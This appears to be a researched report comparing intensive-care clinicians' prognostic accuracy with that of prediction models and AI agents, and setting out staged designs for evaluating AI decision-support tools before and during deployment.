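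The result depends on the treatment. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.095, compared with 0.069 for following the doctors' predictions, because missed cases count much more than unnecessary treatment at this threshold. Flechet and colleagues explain that prevention currently consists mainly of supporting the circulation and avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys. All patients can receive this care. A forecast would matter more for deciding who should receive a toxic new drug.

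Flechet and colleagues calculated net benefit at every possible threshold, using the percentages rather than the yes-or-no answers. On admission, the doctors' percentages had a higher net benefit than both simple policies at thresholds up to 26%, and the model's did at thresholds up to 74%. On the first morning, the doctors' useful range was mainly 0–10%, compared with 0–48% for the model, even though the doctors had the higher AUROC. After 24 hours, the doctors' range extended to 67% with some gaps, and the model's to 50% or 58% (the paper gives both figures). These ranges are based on only a handful of patients at the higher thresholds, and they do not show how large the benefit is.

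The doctors' yes-or-no answers from the first morning suggest that they had a good sense of which patients were in danger but set their percentages too high. The answers fit 11 true and 24 false positives among 187 patients, which gives a net benefit of about 0.027 at a 20% threshold. The percentages were not useful at that threshold, so the doctors must have given many patients a risk above 20% and still answered no.

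A hospital that found this overestimation in its own baseline could correct for it without buying a model, by checking how often past patients given a 30% risk by its doctors developed acute kidney injury. Combining the doctors' percentages with the AKIpredictor's did not rank patients significantly better than the doctors alone, but it improved calibration and widened the range over which the predictions were useful. Flechet and colleagues fitted the combination with a regression and do not describe testing it on other patients. Such a regression corrects overestimation in its own data almost automatically, so the improvement may have little to do with the AKIpredictor.

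### Noise between clinicians and within one clinician

A group of clinicians can be well calibrated on average while its members disagree widely about each patient. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* calls this unwanted variation "noise" and distinguishes it from "bias", an error in a consistent direction, such as everyone on the unit overestimating the risk of death by ten percentage points. If half overestimate the risk and half underestimate it by that much, the average is right, but a patient's forecast depends on who is on duty.

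Part of the variation is level noise, in which some clinicians are more pessimistic than others about all patients. Stable pattern noise arises because clinicians weigh particular features differently, as when one doctor is especially pessimistic about patients with liver disease. Occasion noise is variation within one clinician, who may judge the same case differently when tired. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* notes that medical researchers have mostly studied these types of noise as inter-rater reliability (consistency between people) and intra-rater reliability (consistency within one person).

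Measuring disagreement between clinicians requires several of them to judge the same patients. Measuring occasion noise, the variation in one clinician's judgments of the same case, requires the clinician to judge that case more than once. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* describes a pilot study in which 20 ICU clinicians estimated the probability of death for a series of written cases. Case 3 was repeated as case 51 without their knowledge, and some gave it a different probability the second time. Occasion noise is nearly impossible to measure at the bedside because a real patient cannot be repeated. Disagreement between clinicians is easy to find there. In the study of daily predictions, 75% of patients who stayed at least four days had caregivers who disagreed about whether they would survive.

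Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. For many estimates of the same quantity:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise is the standard deviation of clinicians' random errors. When *k* clinicians judge independently, averaging their estimates divides the noise by √*k*. Suppose clinicians overestimate a patient's risk by 9 percentage points on average, with a noise of 12 points. The typical error of one clinician is then √(81 + 144) = 15 points. Averaging four clinicians' estimates halves the noise to 6 points and reduces the typical error to about 11. Averaging more estimates cannot reduce it below 9, because the clinicians share the same bias.

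Four colleagues on one unit rarely make independent estimates, because they have read the same notes and heard the same handover. If the correlation between their random errors is 0.5, averaging their estimates reduces the noise only from 12 to about 9.5 points, and the total error is still 13 points.

Averaging clinicians' estimates still improves accuracy in intensive care. *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?* compared separate survival estimates from the junior doctor, the fellow (a doctor training in critical care) and the attending physician for 269 ICU admissions. The juniors' Brier score was 0.126, the fellows' 0.127 and the attending physicians' 0.119. The average of the junior's and the fellow's estimates scored 0.117, slightly but significantly better than the attending physician alone. Its AUROC of 0.85 was no higher than the fellow's, so most of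 the improvement was in the size of the estimates, since averaging makes extreme ones more moderate.

The performance of an averaged prediction depends on which physicians are included as well as how many. *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* found that performance improved on average as researchers combined the predictions of two, three and four physicians, but the best result came from combining the two types of physician who performed best individually.

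Adding up yes-or-no votes is a cruder way to combine opinions. In Groningen, the number of pessimistic votes among the student, nurse and physician had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the physician's vote alone. This gain may not reflect better judgement, because three votes produce four possible scores instead of two, which breaks some ties between patients and can by itself raise the AUROC.

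A hospital measuring its baseline should therefore store each clinician's estimate separately and calculate the average afterwards. The individual estimates are the right comparison for a tool that one doctor will consult alone. Comparing the tool with the average as well shows whether it does better than asking two doctors, which takes only a few minutes. The average is useful only if the doctors write down their estimates before the ward round, because a junior who has just heard the consultant say 10% is unlikely to write 40%.

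## How accurate intensive-care clinicians are, alone and against models

Published results give a rough idea of what to expect, but they can't replace a hospital's own baseline. AUROCs for clinicians' forecasts of death range from about 0.6 to 0.9. Much of that variation comes from how researchers asked the question and which patients they included.

### Forecasts of death and disability

*Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, a 2006 review by Sinuff and colleagues, gives one of the more favourable estimates of physicians' accuracy. Their forecasts of death had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 across eight studies. The patients in those studies were treated at least 20 years ago, so the figure may not hold for current intensive care.

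Detsky and colleagues (2017) asked physicians and nurses to predict patients' survival and function six months after ICU admission. Function means what a survivor can still do, such as walk or think clearly, and families often care about it as much as survival. Cox and colleagues report that the study covered 303 patients and that nurses' forecasts were most accurate for death in hospital. Staff forecasts also significantly improved how well existing prediction models discriminated between patients. Cox and colleagues add that nobody has confirmed these results in a large enough population, and that research in other settings has found the opposite.

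Their own study in Groningen gave much lower figures. Students, nurses and physicians answered yes or no within three hours of an emergency admission. Of the 827 patients, 178 (22%) died in hospital.

| | Students | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients they expected to die in hospital | 11% | 15% | 17% |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| AUROC for death within six months | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
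| Approximate sensitivity for death in hospital | 28% | 34% | 45% |
| Approximate specificity for death in hospital | 94% | 90% | 91% |

The last two rows are calculated from the death rate, the share of pessimistic answers and the AUROCs. They suggest that physicians predicted fewer than half the deaths, and that only a little over half of the patients they expected to die did.

All three groups predicted fewer deaths than occurred, but this does not necessarily mean they were too optimistic. If every patient on a unit had a 22% risk of death, a doctor who knew this would predict survival for each of them, because survival is more likely than death, and about 22 in 100 would still die. To tell whether clinicians are too optimistic, a study has to ask them for each patient's percentage risk of death instead of a prediction that the patient will live or die.

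Some of the students had completed just one year of medical or nursing school, yet they ranked patients almost as well as the nurses did. This may be due more to the timing than to the nurses' ability. Three hours after admission, nobody has seen how the patient responds to treatment, and Cox and colleagues note that earlier studies allowed up to 24 hours. Asking so early and asking for yes-or-no answers probably both help explain why the Groningen physicians scored so far below 0.85.

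Ramos, Dias and Forte (2018), in *Physicians’ ability to predict hospital mortality in acutely deteriorating patients*, asked physicians for their predictions even earlier, when patients were referred for an ICU bed in a Brazilian hospital that had too few. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.61 across 2,374 referrals. Of the patients predicted to survive without disability, 34% died, as did 66% of those predicted to survive with severe disability and 94% of those predicted to die.

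Physicians explicitly predicted only 51 of the 859 deaths, or 6%, so the study's sensitivity of 31% fits these numbers only if the researchers also counted a forecast of severe disability as a forecast of death. When physicians predicted death, they were almost always right, but that may be partly because patients whom doctors expect to die are less likely to get a scarce bed.

### Ninety per cent correct in Shanghai

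Huang and colleagues report a result that seems far better. Within 24 hours of admission, physicians and nurses in Shanghai predicted whether each of 312 patients would be alive on day 28. The physicians were right 90.1% of the time and the nurses 64.4%.

But only 15.1% of the patients died, so always predicting survival would have been right about 84.9% of the time. The physicians' 90.1% was 5 percentage points higher, so they made about a third fewer errors. That figure gives more weight to physicians who filled in more questionnaires. When Huang and colleagues averaged the physicians' individual scores instead, the result was 86.7%, less than 2 points better than always predicting survival.

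The Groningen figures look similar by this measure. They imply that students were right about 80% of the time, nurses 78% and physicians 81%. Always predicting survival would have been right 78% of the time, but would have identified none of the patients in danger.

Many of the Shanghai patients were also easy to predict. Two thirds came to the ICU after surgery, most of it planned. Physicians were right in 78% of forecasts for patients with an APACHE II score above 14 and, by subtraction from the total, in about 98% of forecasts for everyone else. Huang and colleagues don't give the death rate among the sicker patients, so it is unclear whether 78% is good.

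The nurses' predictions were 20 percentage points less accurate than always predicting survival would have been, and nurses with less than five years in intensive care were right only 52.7% of the time. If these less experienced nurses judged roughly the same mix of patients as everyone else, missed deaths can explain at most 15 of their 47 percentage points of error. The remaining errors, about a third of all their predictions, must have been predictions of death for patients who lived.

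Huang and colleagues suggest that junior nurses are too busy carrying out orders and keeping records to assess a patient's overall condition. That could explain missed deaths, but it doesn't obviously explain so many false alarms. Only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, and most of the others declined because they doubted they could predict outcomes. The three nurses with more than ten years' experience were right in 92.7% of forecasts, slightly more often than physicians with the same experience. These results come from too few nurses for other hospitals to rely on them when deciding whose forecasts to collect.

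### Good ranking, inflated risks

The PREMIUMS study in Ghent, Belgium, collected staff forecasts for 602 ICU admissions. Staff put the average risk of dying in the ICU at 15.1%, which would mean about 91 deaths, but only about 51 patients (8.5%) died.

They were nevertheless good at telling which patients were at higher risk. In a sub-analysis of 162 patients, reported in the abstracts of the *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2022), the AUROC for ICU death was 0.848 for nurses and 0.899 for physicians. If these patients died at the same rate as the rest, only about 14 of them died, so the difference between nurses and physicians could easily be due to chance.

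When the Leuven doctors predicted kidney injury, they also ranked patients well but overestimated the risk. Such overestimates matter because doctors may tell a family that the risk is nearly twice what it is. A well-calibrated tool could improve clinicians' estimates even if it ranked patients no better than they do, but so could a correction based on their own past forecasts.

### Clinicians against scores and models

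*Predicting hospital mortality* (Patrício, Marques and colleagues, 2012) compared mortality predictions by the staff of an ICU in Porto with those of SAPS II, an older severity score. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021) compared four physicians in Maastricht with a model trained on data from 1,244 emergency patients with sepsis. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, compared three ICU clinicians with Decision2Care, an AI agent that chooses which parts of a patient's record to read and then estimates the probability of death.

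| | Patients | Basis of the clinicians' forecasts | Clinicians' AUROC | Score's or model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrício and colleagues, death in hospital | 72 | Patients on their own unit | 0.77 (consultants), 0.67 (residents) | 0.84 |
| van Doorn and colleagues, death within 31 days | 100 | Records | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Bao and colleagues, death within 30 days | 72 | Records | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.90 |
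| Bao and colleagues, death within 90 days | 72 | Records | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.84 |

The Porto study included only 18 deaths. The confidence interval is 0.74 to 0.95 for SAPS II and 0.63 to 0.91 for consultants, so the consultants may have been as good as the score or better.

The Maastricht comparison had even fewer deaths, 13 among 100 patients. The model flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 92%, while the physicians' sensitivity averaged 72%. The paper reports a confidence interval of 87% to 95% for the model's sensitivity, which is far too narrow, because flagging 12 of 13 deaths is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%.

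The answer format does not explain this gap, though it may explain the one in Groningen. Every AUROC in the Maastricht comparison equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the researchers seem to have reduced the model's percentages to yes or no as well. But the model was trained on patients from the same emergency department and might do worse elsewhere, as the Dutch discharge model did. The physicians also had to judge patients they could not see.

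Bao and colleagues deliberately chose cases that the agent tended to get wrong. Its forecast of death within 90 days was wrong in 33 of the 72 cases, or 46%, compared with 26% in the full set of patients. A raw comparison on these cases would favour the clinicians, so the AUROCs in the table are weighted to match the original mix of patients. Even without the weighting, the agent's AUROC did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' average forecast. With only 72 cases and three clinicians, this is weak evidence that the agent and the clinicians are equally good.

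The clinicians spent a median of 3.4 minutes on each forecast. At that speed, one doctor could judge 100 records in under six hours, so a hospital could collect a baseline of this kind even if it could not organise one on the ward.

Bao and colleagues also asked the clinicians to review the agent's forecasts, and the clinicians judged 84% at least defensible. But seeing a forecast may make a doctor more likely to find it defensible. The clinicians' own forecasts, which they made before seeing the agent's, are better evidence of whether they agreed with it.

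How well clinicians do against a model can depend as much on the model chosen as on their skill. In a separate test on 5,999 ICU records, Bao and colleagues compared the agent's forecasts after 12 hours with three severity scores calculated at 24 hours. For patients with a brain haemorrhage or a head injury, the agent's AUROC was about 0.87, at least 0.11 higher than any of the scores. For the other six conditions, including sepsis and acute kidney injury, there was no clear difference. In the first two groups, the agent read the nurses' newest neurological observations almost every hour, which may explain its advantage. A unit that treats many brain injuries could find that its doctors outperform an old score and wrongly assume that they would also outperform a newer model.

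### The Bern study of organ failure

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the university hospital in Bern designed a study, AI4ICU-Obs (registration number NCT06814327), that avoids several of these weaknesses. The researchers ask clinicians about organ failure in the coming hours instead of death weeks later. The central hypothesis in ETH Zurich's registration, *Assessment of Organ Failure Risk Predictions in ICU (AI4ICU-Obs)*, is that the treating physician and the best published machine-learning models are similarly accurate.

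The study includes adults admitted to the ICU as emergencies who have an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously. It excludes patients with a neurological condition that impairs consciousness, those on a machine that does the work of the heart or lungs, and those receiving end-of-life care. Physicians and nurses fill in questionnaires during the first 72 hours after admission. Some are treating the patient, and others are not involved in the care.

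| Outcome | How far ahead | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Circulatory failure | 8 hours | Primary |
| Respiratory failure | 24 hours | Secondary |
| Kidney failure | 48 hours | Exploratory |
| Death | Not given | Exploratory |

The researchers run the models afterwards, on the same patients and time points, so no clinician sees a model's prediction. They choose the models through a systematic literature search. Each model has to be open source and use only data that an ICU routinely collects.

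The primary outcome is the clinicians' AUROC minus the model's. According to Syfrah's copy of the registration, the researchers will treat clinicians as non-inferior, meaning not meaningfully worse, if the result rules out a deficit of more than 0.025. This is a demanding test, because even if clinicians and the model were equally accurate, the standard error of the difference would have to be below about 0.013 for the study to show non-inferiority. The Leuven doctors' AUROC on admission had a standard error of about 0.06. A difference measured on the same patients is more precise than a single AUROC, and repeated questionnaires add information, but the study could still be inconclusive.

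The registration lists 499 patients. Another copy of it, *Assessing organ failure risk predictions in ICU patients*, gives an estimate of 690, so the researchers may have recruited fewer patients than they planned.

Asking both treating and uninvolved clinicians is the most useful part of the design. If the treating clinicians are more accurate, the difference gives some idea of how much a doctor learns from looking after a patient.

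The scoring also puts treating physicians at a disadvantage, as Flechet and colleagues suspected in Leuven. When physicians foresee a failure and prevent it, their prediction counts as a false alarm, and a model that did not predict the failure counts as correct.

Comparing clinicians with the best of several models may give the models an unfair advantage. If ten models are equally good, the one that scores highest on the study's patients does so by luck, and its score will overstate its accuracy. Researchers could remove this advantage by choosing the model before looking at its results or by testing the highest scorer on new patients.

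Burger, Pasquier and colleagues presented an early report, *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They found "notable gains relative to clinicians" when published models predicted circulatory and respiratory failure. The abstract doesn't name the registration, but the question and several of the investigators are the same. The abstract also contains no numbers, so the gain in AUROC could be, for example, 0.03 or 0.15.

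If the full results agree, they will contradict the study's hypothesis, which makes the finding more credible than one the researchers had hoped for. The researchers do not appear to have published those results by October 2026. ETH Zurich has registered a trial of an alert system called ICU Beacon at the same hospital. ETH Zurich's *icu background early awareness for critical deterioration* lists the trial as not yet enrolling.

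### Twenty cases, judged twice

In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians with and without a model's predictions. Their model, MDS-ICU, combines a ten-second ECG with routine data. They trained and tested it on the records of 27,062 patients from the American database MIMIC-IV. Across all test records, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.86.

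For the comparison, the researchers randomly picked 20 cases and sent them to four clinicians with ICU experience. The clinicians answered four yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient would die in hospital, need vasopressors, need a ventilator, or have poor kidney function. They then saw the model's probabilities and could revise their answers.

Four clinicians were each compared with the model on four questions, making 16 comparisons. Working alone, the clinicians did better than the model in 2, about as well in 5 and worse in 9. After seeing its predictions, they did better in 6, about as well in 5 and worse in 5. Their Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose by 12% on average. López Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the model outperforms clinicians and improves their predictions.

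Twenty cases are too few to support either conclusion. About 15% of the records in the database come from patients who died in hospital, so a random sample of 20 would contain about three such cases. Given three, a doctor who recognises two thirds of deaths in the long run would recognise all of them about 30% of the time, and one or none about 26% of the time. She could therefore appear excellent or poor depending on which cases she happened to get.

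Using four clinicians does not solve this, because all of them judged the same patients.

The clinicians had also already read every case once, so some of the improvement may come from a second look or from catching their own slips. To measure how much, the researchers would have needed other clinicians to judge the cases twice without seeing the model's predictions.

Two of the four questions also concern treatment rather than illness, as López Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a patient receives vasopressors depends partly on the treating team's habits, which the model had learned from thousands of records but an outside clinician would have had to guess. The model's data also include whether the patient has already been on a ventilator, and many such patients will still need one the next day. This probably accounts for part of the model's very high AUROC of 0.97 on the ventilator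 question.

The test is still worth repeating on a few hundred cases, with a control group, because clinicians who had seen the model's predictions did better than the model slightly more often than they did worse. If the larger test confirmed this, clinicians using the model would be more accurate than either clinicians or the model alone.

### Differences by outcome, horizon and profession

Death is the best-studied outcome. Clinicians usually rank patients' risk of dying moderately well, and sometimes very well when they can answer with a percentage. The studies are small and don't consistently show that either older scores or newer models do better than clinicians. Clinicians seem to be weaker at estimating how large the risk is, and they overestimated it in both Belgian studies.

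Results for organ failure conflict. Doctors in Leuven ranked patients by risk of kidney injury slightly better than the AKIpredictor did, but in the early report from Bern, models did better than doctors for the heart and lungs. The time horizon may partly explain the conflict. Warning signs of circulatory failure in the next eight hours may appear in measurements that arrive every few minutes, and a model can use all of them while a doctor is with another patient. A forecast for the next week depends more on the diagnosis and the treatment plan, which a doctor knows well. This explanation is a guess, because no study has compared the same clinicians and the same model over both horizons.

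The Groningen staff ranked patients about as well for six months as for the hospital stay. However, 178 of the 238 deaths within six months happened in hospital, so three quarters of the deaths were the same in both analyses. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well staff can forecast what happens after a patient goes home.

None of these studies measured how well clinicians predict readmission after discharge from the ICU, the outcome that matters for a tool like Pacmed Critical. Doctors who recognise a dying patient may not recognise one who will be readmitted, because most patients look fairly well on the day they leave.

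Physicians scored higher than nurses in Groningen, Ghent and Shanghai, but the difference was large only in Shanghai. It is also uncertain whether experience makes physicians more accurate. Consultants did better than residents in Porto and had higher sensitivity in Maastricht. In Shanghai, however, physicians with more than ten years in intensive care were right in 90.3% of forecasts, compared with 89.9% for those with less than five years. Ramos and colleagues found no effect of expertise. Perhaps experience helps little because physicians rarely find out whether their forecasts were right.

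### What clinicians know that a model doesn't

In Maastricht and in the tests of Decision2Care and MDS-ICU, the clinicians had only records. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out whatever a doctor learns by examining the patient. It can also leave out basic facts that any doctor on the ward would know. MDS-ICU doesn't use the patient's current medication, and the clinicians received the same information as the model, so they had to judge critically ill patients without knowing which drugs they were on. Such comparisons probably make clinicians look worse than they would be at the bedside.

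Clinicians can use what they know about other people's decisions to predict outcomes. Huang and colleagues note that outcomes in Shanghai depend partly on the family's expectations and financial situation, and the staff could ask about both. A doctor who knows that a family wants to stop treatment can predict the patient's death more accurately than a model that uses only blood tests and vital signs. But she is then predicting the decision to stop treatment rather than whether the patient could have survived.

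Other information has no such drawback. The doctor may know that a low platelet count has a harmless cause, that the surgeon found more disease than expected, or that the patient was bedridden before admission. If the model's data lack these facts, a doctor can forecast better than the model in such cases, even if the doctor is less accurate overall.

Researchers can test this by fitting one equation to both forecasts:

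log odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log odds of the clinician's forecast + *c* × log odds of the model's forecast

If *b* is clearly above zero, the clinician's forecast contains information that the model's does not. If *c* is also clearly above zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks, and the combination should predict better than either one.

The Groningen figures show how much a doctor's opinion might add to a model's estimate. With a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 91%, physicians predict death five times as often for patients who die as for those who survive. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death, and a physician who hasn't seen that estimate makes a prediction. If the physician's errors were independent of the model's, a prediction of death would raise the estimated risk to about 56%, and a prediction of survival would lower it to about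 13%.

The real effect will be smaller, because the physician and the model both use the same lactate and blood pressure readings. If the model already accounts for half of the physician's evidence, measured on the log-odds scale, the physician's prediction of death raises the estimated risk only to about 36%.

The evidence that combining forecasts helps is promising but inconsistent. Combining them improved discrimination in the study by Detsky and colleagues, but in the Leuven study it clearly improved calibration but not discrimination. Burger and colleagues also conclude that models can complement clinicians' judgement, but they give no figure.

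Decision2Care's mistakes suggest that the gain is limited. In 20 of the 33 cases where the agent wrongly predicted death or survival at 90 days, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong. A majority vote among the clinicians could have corrected at most the other 13. It would also have introduced an error in any case where the agent was right and most of the clinicians were wrong, and Bao and colleagues do not report how many such cases there were.

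A formula can combine a doctor's estimate with a model's prediction, using weights derived from past cases. This differs from a doctor adjusting her own estimate after seeing the prediction. The formula only works if she records her estimate before seeing the prediction. Otherwise, her estimate already contains part of the prediction, and the formula counts that part twice.

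## Evaluation designs before an AI tool guides intensive care

Developers and hospitals can test a prognostic tool in stages, giving it more influence over patients' care at each one. The stages range from running the model on old records, which affects nobody, to a randomised trial, which may change the treatment of hundreds of people. Good results at one stage are a reason to move to the next, but every design misses some failures, even when researchers carry it out carefully.

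| Design | Who sees the output | What researchers compare | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Researchers | Predictions and recorded outcomes | Faults in the live data feed |
| Silent-mode study | Researchers, but not the treating team | Live predictions and later outcomes | How the treating team would respond |
| Survey of current decisions | Nobody | Clinicians' answers | Whether clinicians do what they say |
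| Vignettes and simulation | Clinicians, for patients not in their care | Decisions with different advice or none | Effects of real workload and long use |
| Small supervised live use | Treating clinicians, under close supervision | Advice and actual decisions | Rare harms and effects on survival |
| Randomised trial | Treating clinicians in one group | Outcomes in the two groups | Why the tool helped or failed, and slow changes in skill |

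### Old records and live data

Most published models have only been validated retrospectively. For example, *Early prediction of circulatory failure in the intensive care unit* describes an early-warning model that researchers in Bern and Zurich developed using 240 patient-years of data. The model predicted 90% of circulatory failures, but that figure doesn't show how many of them the staff had already anticipated.

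Old records can also make a model look faster than it is. If a nurse takes blood at 6:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 7:15, the database may store the result under 6:00. A model tested on that database then receives the result 75 minutes earlier than it could on the ward.

Retrospective validation is weaker still for software that recommends treatment. Researchers can check a predicted death against the record, but if the AI Clinician sepsis model recommends a dose the patient never received, they can't know what that dose would have done. Imperial College London still began with retrospective validation, and HDR UK Gateway's *Retrospective Validation of the AI Clinician Algorithm for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* records its application to use patient data for this purpose.

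A silent-mode study runs the model on live patient data while hiding its output from the treating team. It can expose late results, missing measurements and predictions that arrive after the doctor has acted. Because the team never sees the model's predictions, they can't become self-fulfilling by changing treatment, though the team's own forecasts still can.

Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is the protocol for a study, also called XP1, in four ICUs at two English NHS hospital trusts. The study aims to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. The researchers collect the doses that the treating doctors choose, and other ICU doctors assess the system's output. According to *AI Clinician XP2*, the follow-up study's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these assessors were off duty and received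 the patient data in batches, without names.

An assessor can give a medical opinion on an AI tool's advice without the advice being used to treat patients. But if the AI and the treating doctor choose different doses, comparing them doesn't show which dose was better. The assessor's approval doesn't show this either, because it is only another opinion.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists XP1 (*Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*) as enrolling, but DecenTrialz lists its status as unknown. The "enrolling" label is probably out of date, because the XP2 registration describes XP1 in the past tense.

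The silent period is also the best time to measure clinicians' unaided accuracy, because the model is already making predictions for the unit's patients and the clinicians have not yet seen the model's predictions. A hospital only has to ask the clinicians for their own forecasts at the same moments. AI4ICU-Obs, the Bern study of organ failure, makes much the same comparison by running the models afterwards.

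In a silent study, where doctors don't see the model's predictions, researchers should decide in advance what to do if a prediction looks alarming. The study is no longer silent if they warn the doctor, but if they say nothing and the patient deteriorates, they may feel they withheld something useful, even though nobody yet knows whether the model's predictions are worth acting on. A safety rule can cover obvious emergencies, such as a potassium result the team seems to have missed, without revealing any predictions.

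### A survey before the discharge tool

In 2021, before the planned introduction of the AI tool Pacmed Critical, researchers asked physicians at two Dutch university hospitals how they decided on discharge. *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports that 64 of the 93 physicians answered. Two intensivists from the Amsterdam hospital had helped develop the tool, but the Leiden physicians had not.

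The most useful answers concerned the predicted risk at which physicians would act.

| Median answer | Leiden | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Would postpone discharge at or above | 40% | 20% |
| Would accept discharge at or below | 20% | 10% |

The same prediction of 30% would therefore lead the typical Amsterdam physician to postpone a discharge but not the typical Leiden physician. Answers also varied within each hospital. In Leiden, the middle half of physicians gave thresholds between 20% and 50% for postponing.

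These thresholds are high for an outcome that occurs after about 5% of discharges. Most predictions will be close to that rate, so a physician who waits for a predicted risk of 40% would hardly ever change a decision because of the tool. The researchers had not told the physicians how common the outcome was, and recommend covering it in training. A hospital that skipped the survey might install an accurate tool, see no change in decisions, and wrongly conclude that the model was inaccurate.

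The answers also suggest physicians knew a prediction could influence them. Only a minority thought no risk score would affect their behaviour, and 91% were willing to consult the prediction before deciding. Physicians most often chose to have it shown at the late-morning rounds or bedside meeting, where several colleagues would see it at once.

Several physicians said they would accept a high risk of readmission if another patient, such as a liver-transplant patient, needed the bed. Another physician objected to combining readmission and death in one number, since a high risk of readmission might be acceptable but a high risk of death would not. Measuring the model's AUROC would not have revealed either problem.

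The survey does not measure accuracy. Physicians gave a median certainty of 7 out of 10, but the paper describes the question in two ways, as certainty that a patient would not be readmitted and as certainty about their own estimate of the risk. Neither can be checked against outcomes without knowing which patients the physicians had in mind. Physicians may also behave differently on a full unit than their survey answers suggest.

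### Written cases, simulated patients and imitation tests

Vignettes and simulations are the first stage of evaluation in which clinicians respond to the tool, and the only one in which researchers can safely give them dangerous advice. In the Imperial simulation, for example, researchers showed doctors recommendations for extreme drug doses. But such experiments last minutes or hours, and reliance on a tool may develop over months.

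A newer design compares the software's recommendations with people's. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is the protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of the AI ventilator assistant (AVA), which is for patients on a ventilator who have sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs. The test is named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's.

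According to the protocol, hospitals want some evidence that a system works before they deploy it, but early-stage researchers rarely have such data. An imitation test could rule out the most bizarre recommendations by showing that a system's advice looks like ordinary medical practice. It couldn't show that the advice is right, because clinicians can agree on a poor treatment. Advice that looks exactly like a colleague's may even worsen automation bias, since nothing about a wrong recommendation would alert the doctor.

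### Supervised use at the bedside

According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, XP2 would run the AI Clinician on dedicated computers beside patients in the first 24 hours of sepsis, in three ICUs at Imperial's hospitals and one at University College London Hospitals. The investigators want to know whether this is feasible before they plan a large randomised trial. The registration lists 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors, and lists enrolment as not yet begun.

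To limit the risk, the investigators include only senior trainees, fellows and consultants, and only patients who are eligible for full treatment and likely to survive for more than a day. These precautions are sensible for a first live study, but they exclude the junior doctors who might rely on the system most, as well as patients whose treatment the team has already limited.

A study of 64 participants cannot establish safety or show an effect on survival. Even if all of them were patients and none were harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be almost 5%.

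The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers this stage. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022 for small, early studies of AI decision support with real patients. It treats the clinicians who use a system as subjects of the study alongside the patients, and asks researchers to report:

- how they recruited users, how they chose the number, and what training the users received
- how often users consulted the system, and whether they used it as intended
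- how often users agreed with it, why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds
- how usable the system was, and how users' performance changed as they gained experience

The DECIDE-AI item on changed minds comes close to requiring a baseline, because researchers can't reliably report a change unless they know what the clinician thought beforehand. But the guideline doesn't require them to measure how accurate that earlier judgement was. A study could comply fully by reporting that doctors changed 15% of their decisions, without showing whether the new decisions were better. DECIDE-AI is also a reporting guideline, so it can't require anyone to carry out a study.

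### A trial of the forecast itself

Researchers can also give a score to some clinicians and not others, then compare the accuracy of their forecasts instead of their patients' outcomes. Epistemonikos' *Prognostic Estimates Among ICU Clinicians* (2024) lists such a trial for ProVent-14, which uses clinical variables from a patient's 14th day on a ventilator to predict the risk of death within a year. Researchers have validated it at other hospitals, but it is unclear how often clinicians use it or whether it improves their forecasts.

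The group without the score provides an unaided baseline from the same period, so this design is the most direct test of whether a prognostic tool improves clinicians' accuracy. Its one weakness is that ProVent-14 is public and easy to calculate, so clinicians in the comparison group may calculate it themselves, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

More accurate forecasts would not prove that patients receive better care. If a team stops treatment because of the score and the patient dies, the death would count in the trial as evidence that the forecast was accurate.

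### ICU Beacon

ICU Beacon, which is on trial in Bern, alerts clinicians to patients whose organs may be about to fail. The trial follows an earlier study at the same hospital, AI4ICU-Obs, so there was a baseline before deployment. It is unclear from the registration whether Beacon uses the same models as that study.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON)* describes a trial in Bern's adult intensive care, which has a Blue and a Yellow unit, each with two sub-units. Within each unit, the researchers randomly choose one sub-unit to start with Beacon while the other gives standard care, and the two later swap. The researchers plan to include 1,962 patients. Each patient belongs to the group their bed was in on admission.

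BEACON is a cluster-randomised crossover trial. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (2017) explains that each group of patients, or cluster, in such a trial receives each intervention in a separate period. Researchers have to allow for both the clustering and the crossover when they calculate how many patients they need. The *ICU Background Early Awareness for Critical deterioratiON (BEACON) Statistical Analysis Plan* by Rätsch, Faltys and colleagues (2025) was revised in May 2025 to justify the sample size for this design.

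Randomising individual patients would be statistically more efficient but would not work well for an alert system. A nurse who sees an alert about one patient may watch a control patient in the next bed more closely, or she may come to expect alerts and watch the control patient less. Either way, the control group no longer receives standard care.

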